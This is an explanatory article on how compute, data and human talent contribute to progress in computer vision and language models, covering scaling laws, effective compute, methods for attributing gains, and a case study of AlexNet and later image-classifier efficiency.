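# The roles of compute, data and talent in the progress of computer vision, language models and robotics

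## What are the inputs to AI progress, and what is claimed for each?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve through three direct inputs: more compute, meaning more calculation; more or better data; and better algorithms, the methods by which a system learns. People contribute indirectly, by inventing the algorithms and assembling much of the data. Researchers have disagreed for decades about which input matters most. The question has practical consequences because progress is likely to stall where its most important input runs short.

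The dispute looks different in each of the three fields. Computer vision extracts information from images and video, for instance by naming the objects in a photograph or outlining a tumour on a scan. Language models predict text, and chatbots and coding assistants are built on them. Many of the largest now also take in images, so the field overlaps with computer vision. Robotics applies learning to machines that act in the physical world. Its two main problems are manipulation (handling objects) and locomotion (moving from place to place).

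### How a neural network learns

The leading systems in all three fields are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how information passes through layers of simple units, each layer building on the one before. In a vision model, the early layers detect edges and the deeper ones combine them into shapes and faces.

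The network learns these features from examples instead of having people write them in by hand. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves them all a little. It repeats this for millions or trillions of examples. In vision, an example may be a photograph with a label. For a language model, it is a stretch of text and the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. For a robot, it may be a camera image and the movement a human operator made at that moment.

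Every step of this loop uses compute, because producing the output and correcting the weights both take arithmetic. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. Data determines what there is to learn. Human ideas determine the rest, including how the layers connect, what counts as an error, how far to move the weights and which examples to throw away. One such idea is the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, which uses a mechanism called attention to rely more on the relevant parts of its input.

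The mix of inputs also changes as a single model is built. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training, the first, broad stage of training on large datasets, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They describe post-training, which later shapes the model for particular tasks, as only moderately compute-intensive but very labour-intensive. They also find that since January 2025 more of the improvement in general-purpose models has come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, which training compute does not include.

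### Where people come in

Compute, data and algorithms directly determine what model is produced, while people contribute indirectly by improving these inputs. A laboratory that doubles its staff has the same model as before until the new staff produce something, such as a better method or a cleaner dataset. This usually requires experiment compute, the compute used for trial runs, because theory rarely predicts which method will work. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development, which includes these runs.

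One well-known algorithmic improvement came from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which examined how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. The answer gave better models for the same compute. Finding it took both talent (the number, skill and experience of the people doing the work) and experiment compute. The paper has 22 authors, and they trained over 400 models.

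The popular question "compute or talent?" mixes direct and indirect causes. Training compute acts on the model directly, while talent acts through algorithms and data. Compute also acts indirectly, through the trial runs used to develop algorithms. If an analysis attributes half of an improvement to algorithms, that does not mean talent contributed half, because some of the algorithmic gain came from experiments. People also contributed to the gains attributed to data.

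### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the results of training runs.

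A second rule estimates training compute in FLOP as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the 6 by counting about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to produce an output, and about 4 to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 16 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is close to the 3.8 × 10^25 listed in the table of models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

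The constants in the original paper were well off the mark. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper and refitted the formula. Their value for B is about five times the original one. They traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. Their version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

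Two models from the company DeepMind serve as examples. Gopher was large and trained on relatively little text. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. The figures in the last four columns are calculated from the two formulas.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss (L) |
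|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher's loss is high because of the data penalty. Under this formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens could not reach a loss below 1.95 even if it were infinitely large, so using compute for a larger model can make up for missing data only up to a point. The refitted constants put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is also Chinchilla's ratio, while the original constants implied about 70.

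That balance minimises the loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now deliberately train on more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. Llama 3-70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's table, or over 200 per parameter.

The formula is also less reliable as a forecast than it looks. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when researchers fitted it to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

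### Effective compute

Algorithms and data quality enter the formula only through its constants and the choice of N and D. To compare them with compute, researchers estimate the efficiency gain of a newer method or dataset, which is the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to match an older one. With the refitted constants, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach Gopher's loss with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Gopher used, so the better split between parameters and data has an efficiency gain of about 2.

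Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. If Gopher's training method is the reference, Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP count as roughly 1.2 × 10^24. The increase represents the gain from a better training method, not additional hardware.

Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from methods or from data. Strictly, algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from methods, though many papers use the term for both. By one estimate, from Epoch AI, such progress in language models is equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months.

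Algorithmic gains can't always be converted reliably into equivalent compute. An efficiency gain measured on small models may be larger or smaller on big ones, in which case a single multiplier is misleading. Bengio and colleagues also note that new algorithms can bring qualitatively new capabilities. If the older method could not have reached such a capability with any amount of compute, the gain has no finite compute equivalent.

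### How fast the inputs are growing

According to 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports slightly slower growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for notable models across all fields.

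Estimates of data growth are lower and vary more. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year on average, while Epoch AI puts the figure for language datasets at 3.7-fold. Different samples and periods probably explain much of the gap. Both rates are faster than in the past. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, an earlier survey of over 200 models, found historical growth equivalent to about 1.3-fold a year in vision and 1.6-fold in language.

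These rates are reasonably consistent with each other for language models. If developers had kept to Chinchilla's balance, fivefold growth in compute would have meant about 2.2-fold growth in both parameters and tokens. Both data estimates are higher, as expected if developers have come to prefer smaller models trained for longer. But the rates measure only how fast inputs grew, so fivefold growth in compute does not show that compute produced most of the improvement.

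### How to measure the pace of progress

The oldest measure is error on a benchmark, a fixed test given to many systems. In vision, this can be the share of photographs a system mislabels. Benchmark scores are easy to understand but hard to compare over time, because a system that already gets 98 per cent right has almost no room to improve. They also don't always change in proportion to the loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.03 below Gopher's, yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

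One can instead hold the score fixed and track the training compute needed to reach it. This measures the efficiency gain directly and best suits the question of inputs, but it requires knowing or estimating how much compute each system used, which companies often do not publish.

A third approach combines many benchmarks into one index, which can still measure progress after individual tests have become too easy. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best language models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before answering. Models that do not gained 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75.

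The usual measure in robotics is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. This rate depends heavily on the test conditions. A robot that picks up nine out of ten cups from a tidy table may pick up far fewer in an unfamiliar kitchen, and laboratories that use different robot arms, objects and lighting cannot readily compare their success rates.

So the three fields have no common scale for either results or data. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) notes that there is no universal unit of dataset size. Text datasets are measured in tokens and image datasets in pictures, and a picture counts once even if the model sees it many times. Numbers therefore can't settle whether robotics has moved faster than vision, but one can compare the part each input played within its own field.

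### The case for compute

The best-known argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Sutton argues that the available compute hardly changes over the life of a single project, so researchers improve their systems by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but then the gains level off, compute becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the systems with built-in knowledge.

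Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In vision, neural networks with very little built-in knowledge replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

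Sutton objects to researchers spending their time coding human knowledge into machines. He wants them to work on search and learning instead, since those methods keep improving as compute grows. This does not make researchers unimportant, because somebody still has to invent the methods. He writes of speech recognition that massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means took a good deal of talent.

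Sutton attributes the growth of compute to the falling cost of calculation, but Epoch AI finds that most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending. By its figures, chip performance per dollar has lately risen by a factor of about 1.5 each year, well short of the fivefold annual growth in compute. Many people share Sutton's view of the importance of compute. Epoch AI writes in *AI scaling* that "the story of AI progress is dominated by scale", but it means compute, power and data together, which is a broader claim than Sutton's.

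### The case for data

Ten years before Sutton, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all at Google, also argued against elaborate theories but drew a different conclusion. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* argues that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. Machine translation at the time relied mostly on huge tables of memorised phrases, which had displaced hand-written grammatical rules. The paper also cites a program that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole from a collection of other pictures. The same algorithm that gave poor results with thousands of pictures did well with millions.

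"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argues that translation and speech transcription advanced early because people already do both every day, which produces many worked examples. Tasks that people don't routinely do need paid annotators, who are slow and expensive. On this view, a field's progress depends partly on what people happen to record. Fernando Pereira, who co-wrote the article, called data "the best ally we have" when he announced it on Google's research blog.

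Wissner-Gross (2016) tried to quantify the idea in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for the website Edge. For six celebrated advances, he checked how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
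| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects in photographs | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The AI breakthroughs Wissner-Gross examined came, on average, about 18 years after their key algorithms were proposed but less than three years after their key datasets became available. He infers that progress was often held back by a lack of data, and that the right algorithms may already be published but unused.

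This is suggestive but weak evidence. The six cases are all famous successes, so they leave out the datasets that led nowhere. Each system used a variant of the old algorithm, and the changes may have mattered a great deal. The most serious problem is that the argument leaves out compute. Fast enough hardware was also new each time, so it could equally explain why each success came when it did. Deep Blue appears in both essays. Wissner-Gross credits a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and Sutton credits massive search, and dates alone are not enough to decide between them.

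### The case for talent

Others hold that skilled people are the scarce input. They argue that chips can be bought, and that much of the text and many of the images on the web are open to anyone, but that few people can tell which of many plausible experiments is most worth the next month of computing time. Bengio and colleagues list specialised labour, data and compute among the things a developer must have, but do not rank them.

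The rival essays partly support this view. Halevy and colleagues grant that even a trillion words of text do not yield a working model until researchers find out how to extract one. Someone also had to find the dormant algorithms Wissner-Gross describes and adapt them to the hardware of the time. Chinchilla was better than Gopher with about the same compute because researchers had discovered that the usual way of allocating compute was inefficient.

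But the same example can also support the case for compute. The researchers could not have made that discovery without the means to train 400 models, and equally gifted people at a poorer institution would have had to guess. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers about whether a lack of colleagues or a lack of compute holds them back more.

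## How can the contributions of compute, data and people be separated?

Analysts can compare the contributions of compute, data and people in five ways. They can ask researchers what holds them back, fit statistical formulas to past models, run experiments that change one input at a time, estimate how much research output a given amount of research input yields, or study events that cut off one input. The results can differ because the methods don't all address the same question. A formula fitted to ten years of models estimates what contributed to past progress, while a survey records what researchers think limits them now.

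### Dividing up a gain

The simplest calculation divides up the growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency. If training compute rose 1,000-fold over some period and efficiency rose 30-fold, effective compute rose 30,000-fold. Because the two factors multiply, it would be wrong to divide 1,000 by 1,030 and credit compute with 97 per cent of the gain.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 30 is about 1.48, for a total of about 4.48. Compute therefore accounts for 3/4.48, or about 67 per cent, of the gain in effective compute, and efficiency for the other 33 per cent. Counting in doublings gives the same answer, since compute doubled about ten times and efficiency about five times.

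Growth rates also need to be compared on a logarithmic scale. In Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, says that training compute was growing fourfold a year while hardware efficiency improved by 35 per cent a year. He recommends converting both rates to orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which gives about 0.6 and 0.12. By this measure, compute was growing roughly five times as fast, rather than 12 times as Filan suggests.

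The method also works for costs. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, compares two training runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The original run cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the model for $672 in 2024. Gundlach estimates that hardware had become about ten times cheaper per FLOP and that Karpathy needed about a third of the FLOPs. He attributes the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to better use of the chips and other gains that do not reduce the FLOP count. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for just over half of the saving, fewer FLOPs for a quarter and the remainder for a fifth. An analysis that counted only FLOPs would have found only the threefold reduction.

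These calculations are easy once the factors are known, but most of the work goes into estimating efficiency gains, which can't be looked up.

### Fitting a formula to past models

A statistical decomposition begins with a table of past models that lists each one's size, training data, release date and performance. The analyst chooses a formula that relates these quantities, fits its constants to the table, and uses it to predict how well an old model would have done with a newer model's compute, or how well a new model would have done with an older model's compute.

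Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both penalties shrink over time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b measure how quickly the penalties fall over time for a model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. The formula omits E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because it could not be estimated well from the data. About 90 versions of the formula were compared by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the others predicted its loss.

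Ho and colleagues' preferred version implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They extended this rate from 2014 to 2023 to get a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, which they did not observe in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. The base-10 logarithms of the two gains are 4.3 and 6, so compute accounts for about 58 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

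The year term also includes new methods, better data and anything else that changed with time, and Ho and colleagues say they cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. More data of the same quality counts as compute instead, because training on more tokens takes more FLOPs. Talent doesn't appear in the formula, so this kind of decomposition can't estimate what percentage of progress came from people.

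The simpler method tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and its results depend heavily on the level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the compute needed to classify 60 per cent of a set of photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months, but that the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.7 months. Early models could have reached an easy target without much more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little, but they might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so the method attributes nearly all the progress to algorithms.

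When few models are near the chosen level, a single pair can also produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Anson Ho points out in an Epoch AI newsletter post that a fivefold gain in a month compounds to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, over a year.

Finally, a factor's share may refer to differences between models or to improvement at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 32 per cent of the performance differences among 809 language models to training compute, but 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier.

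### When inputs reinforce each other

Taking logarithms gives tidy shares because effective compute assumes that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Performance often doesn't work that way. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model four times, with less or more compute and with ordinary or better data, and gets these benchmark scores:

| | Ordinary data | Better data |
|---|---|---|
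| **Less compute** | 20 | 30 |
| **More compute** | 35 | 65 |

The total gain is 45 points. If the developer adds compute first, the score rises from 20 to 35, and better data then raises it to 65, so compute seems to be worth 15 points and data 30. If the developer improves the data first, the score rises from 20 to 30, and more compute then raises it to 65, so data seems to be worth 10 points and compute 35. Both calculations use the same four models, but compute's share of the gain is 33 per cent in the first and 78 per cent in the second.

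The usual solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what partners earn together. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Here compute gets (15 + 35)/2 = 25 points and data gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20. Erdil and Besiroglu used this method to divide progress in vision among algorithms, compute and data, three inputs with six possible orders. The shares always add up to the total, and two inputs that are interchangeable in every combination get equal shares.

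Compute alone adds 15 points and data alone adds 10, so the other 20 of the 45 points appear only when the developer has both. The Shapley average hides this by giving half of those 20 points to each input. The equal split is a fair rule, but it isn't a measurement, because no experiment could show which input produced a gain that needed both.

Other rules fit the four scores equally well. An analyst could report the joint gain separately, attributing 33 per cent of the total gain to compute alone, 22 per cent to data alone and 44 per cent to the combination. The analyst could also calculate how much of the gain would disappear without each input. The developer would lose 35 points without the extra compute and 30 without the better data, or 78 and 67 per cent of the gain. These shares add up to well over 100 per cent because both include the joint gain.

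The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the inputs. If a gain requires both better data and more compute, each gets half the credit. If the analyst then splits compute into chips and electricity, both of them essential, the three inputs get a third each. Data's share has fallen from a half to a third, although the model has not changed. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies divided the inputs in the same way.

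The choice of scale can also matter, because the size of the joint gain depends on whether one measures points, errors or something else. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis with log-odds, which stretch differences near 0 and 100 per cent, and got similar shares. That makes their result more believable, though other ways of dividing the gain are still possible.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

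Experiments can test combinations of hardware and software that were not available in the past, such as new programs on old computers. Ho and colleagues describe one by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who ran modern programs for solving logic puzzles on hardware from around 1999 and programs from the early 2000s on modern hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, which suggests that better algorithms and better hardware had mattered about equally.

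With neural networks, a researcher trains two models that differ in only one respect and compares how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several components of a small language model this way, both separately and together. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have overstated the total at 21.7, because in this case the improvements overlapped.

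One can also vary two ingredients in a grid, as with the four scores above. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year.

Such experiments come much closer to establishing cause and effect than statistical decomposition, because the researchers decide what changes. Their main weakness is their small scale. The language models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that they extrapolated from runs of 10^18 FLOP or less to models of 10^23 FLOP. If a method's advantage grows or shrinks with compute, a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

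Differences in tuning also make it hard to compare designs fairly. A new design may outperform an old one because researchers have spent years learning how to configure it, and the old one might have done better with equal attention. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and that more extensive tuning might narrow the gap they measured.

The measured rate of efficiency progress depends on which model is used for comparison, and even a perfect experiment would not change this. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. They estimate that these models need half the compute of ordinary transformers at any scale. Their efficiency gain over ordinary transformers therefore stays at a factor of two, so annual progress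 is zero. The same models' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases as the models get larger.

### From research effort to research output

None of the methods described so far measures what people contribute. An analyst can measure this by comparing the growth of research effort, such as the number of researchers or their total pay, with the growth of what the researchers produce.

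One common measure is the return to research, r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If efficiency doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2. For example, if cumulative effort grew eightfold while efficiency grew 64-fold, r would be 2, since 8² = 64. According to Ho, published estimates of r for AI software lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

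Any error in the efficiency figures carries over to the estimates that use them. Many assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, while Ho's own best guess is now closer to tenfold. Using that figure would roughly double r if the figures for research effort stayed the same. But Ho also argues that much of the measured gain may have come from training larger models, because existing methods have a greater advantage at larger scale. If so, the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from compute.

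A narrower task allows a cleaner measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The figure is for the next improvement, not the average of all past ones, so it indicates present returns. It may not hold for large models, where a single experiment can cost far more than the researcher's time.

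A fuller analysis treats labour and experiment compute as separate inputs to a production function, a formula for how much output each combination yields.

### Asking researchers

In a survey, researchers can say what they would do with more of one input, which production data shows only indirectly. The most informative questions require a choice, for example between two more colleagues and twice the computing budget. Asking whether compute is important is less useful, since almost everyone will agree that it is.

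Informal answers of this kind already influence the debate. In his interview with Filan, Sevilla reports that people in some laboratories say compute limits their research. They say they don't hire more researchers because each new one would use compute that the existing staff need. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a few conversations, as Sevilla acknowledges.

A proper survey has a larger and better defined sample, but it still records opinions. Respondents know what delays their own projects but may not know what limits the field. They have also adapted to their circumstances, so someone with little compute may have chosen a topic that needs little and will then truthfully report that compute is no obstacle. People who left research because they lacked resources are not in the sample. Answers about the next project also cannot show how much of the past decade's progress came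 from compute.

### When something cuts off an input

Analysts can sometimes use outside events to study changes they couldn't make in an experiment. A government may restrict chip exports, a website may stop developers from using its text, or a research team may leave for a competitor. If the event affects some laboratories and not others, an analyst can compare how progress changes in the two groups.

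Suppose two groups of laboratories both improve by 12 points a year on some index. Then one group loses access to new chips and gains 7 points the following year, while the other gains 11. The affected group slowed by 5 points and the unaffected group by 1, so the estimated effect of the restriction is 4 points. This calculation assumes both groups would have slowed by the same amount without the restriction.

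That assumption is hard to check. Laboratories may stockpile chips before a restriction takes effect, or rent compute in another country. The unaffected group may publish methods that help the affected one. If laboratories respond by finding more efficient methods, the small fall in performance reflects both the loss of compute and the effort to make up for it. Such a result helps researchers learn how far ideas can replace compute, but not how much compute contributed when it was plentiful. Ho lists the effect of compute shortages on software progress as a question that still needs research.

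### What can distort the estimates

The most basic problem for statistical methods is that training compute, datasets and research staff all grew over the same years. Suppose that scores improved by 10 points a year while compute quadrupled every year. Each quadrupling could have added 10 points and better methods nothing, or the quadrupling could have added 4 points and the methods 6. Both explanations fit the record perfectly. Only models that depart from the trend, such as a recent model trained with little compute, can distinguish between them, and there are few such models. Ho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. The record also lacks the most useful comparisons, such as one between GPT-4 and a version trained with ten times the compute but only the methods of its day.

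Differences between developers make this worse. In the newsletter post, Ho concedes that his study assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A later recalculation with updated data puts the efficiency gain at between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval.

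Analysts also mostly see the projects that worked. If a laboratory tests 20 methods and publishes one, outsiders see the benefit of that method and the resources used for perhaps one experiment. The other 19 also took staff time and compute, so the return to research looks higher than it was. Failures may be common at large scale. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many methods look good on small models but disappoint on large ones.

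Benchmarks cause two opposite errors. When a benchmark is nearly solved, whichever input grew last will seem to have contributed little. Developers can also train models for a particular test, which raises the score faster than general ability. This may show up in the formula as better software. Ho thinks this possibility should make people slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast software progress, though he says he doesn't know by how much.

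Analysts often have to guess the compute figures. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI made one estimate from the hardware Google probably had and another from the model's benchmark scores. Both came to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which Sevilla said could be off by a factor of five. Estimating compute from scores is reasonable, but using that estimate to show that compute explains scores is circular. Random errors in the estimates usually weaken the apparent link between compute and performance, and the year term may then include some of compute's contribution.

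It is also not always clear which compute to count. In distillation, developers use a large model, the teacher, to train a small one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities while using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher makes the small model look like a dramatic advance in efficiency.

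### Past contributions and present bottlenecks

Even a perfect account of past progress would not show what limits the next step, because it attributes progress only to inputs that changed. If compute grew 1,000-fold and the amount of data stayed the same, none of the progress would be attributed to data, yet data may now be the main obstacle because it didn't grow.

The scaling law from the previous section shows this. If a predecessor of Gopher had half as many parameters and was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, the formula would attribute all of Gopher's improvement over it to the larger size. But doubling Gopher's size again would reduce its loss by only about 0.011, while doubling its data would reduce it by about 0.030, nearly three times as much, for the same doubling of training compute.

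Sevilla distinguishes between inputs by asking which constraints are "taut", meaning that loosening them would allow further progress. In 2024 he thought compute was taut but data was not. The largest known training sets contained about 50 trillion tokens, while he estimated that the indexed web held 500 trillion tokens of text, and he expected developers with more chips to find enough data to use them. He did not claim that data had contributed little to earlier models.

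Such a judgement can go out of date quickly, and it depends on the kind of data. Web text could be abundant, as Sevilla found, while detailed records of skilled work remained scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a lack of data could stop AI from rapidly accelerating its own development. One objection it considers is that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow the process without preventing it.

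## What drove progress in computer vision?

Modern computer vision is usually dated from the 2012 ImageNet challenge, in which programs had to name the main object in photographs. According to *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020), the winner, a neural network called AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 16.4 per cent, meaning that the right label was not among its five best guesses for about one photograph in six. The runner-up used established, hand-designed techniques and had an error about 10 percentage points higher.

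### Taking AlexNet apart

The photographs came from ImageNet, which Deng and colleagues introduced in *ImageNet* (2009). Fei-Fei Li's group took the dataset's categories from a dictionary database, searched the web for pictures of each one, and paid tens of thousands of online workers to check the results. The challenge used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.28 million training photographs.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. They split the network into two parallel paths so that it would fit on the cards. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that training used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, about a millionth of what the language model Gopher used nine years later.

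Most of the ideas in AlexNet predated it. It is a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, and Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. Its newer parts included dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep the network from memorising its examples.

Without ImageNet, the network would probably have failed. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that even 1.28 million photographs were too few for a network of that size, and that they had to add shifted and mirrored copies to prevent severe overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. But ImageNet alone was not enough, since the winners in 2010 and 2011 also had more than a million labelled photographs and their error rates were about 28 and 26 per cent.

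The second graphics card made only a small difference. A version with half as many detectors in each convolutional layer, trained on one card, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher and would still have won easily. Without any graphics cards, each run would have taken many times longer, and the three researchers could have tried far fewer designs.

Without those three researchers, the breakthrough would probably have come later. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained convolutional networks on graphics cards and won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, though nobody can test this.

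Every contestant in 2012 had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards, so the winner's 10-point lead over the runner-up mostly reflects the method and the people who made it work. But between LeCun's 1989 network and the 2012 winner, the data and hardware changed far more than the basic method. Still, Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy cut the 1989 network's error by more than half by adding modern techniques, with no extra data or compute.

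### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much less compute later networks needed to do what AlexNet had done. They retrained public versions of well-known networks and counted the FLOPs each one used before it reached AlexNet's level. They set that level at 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy, the score of their own retrained AlexNet. (The contest entry did better because it averaged the outputs of several networks.)

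Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, the original Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in density every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain in hardware efficiency.

The efficiency gain has two parts. A newer network may need fewer passes through the training photographs, or fewer FLOPs for each pass.

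| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOPs per pass | Total efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more compute than AlexNet per pass through the training photographs, but it needed so few passes that it used less compute overall. EfficientNet-b0 reached the target accuracy in four passes, while AlexNet took 90. Every network trained on the same photographs, however many passes it made.

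Hernandez and Brown attribute the gains to several innovations. Sparsity leaves out many of the connections between units, and batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Batch normalisation had cut the compute for one earlier network 14-fold. They also credit residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past a layer), automated searches for good designs, and choosing the right size of network for the task. For example, shrinking the network ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's level of accuracy made it 2.1 times as efficient. They did not test every innovation separately, and they relied partly on the inventors' own claims.

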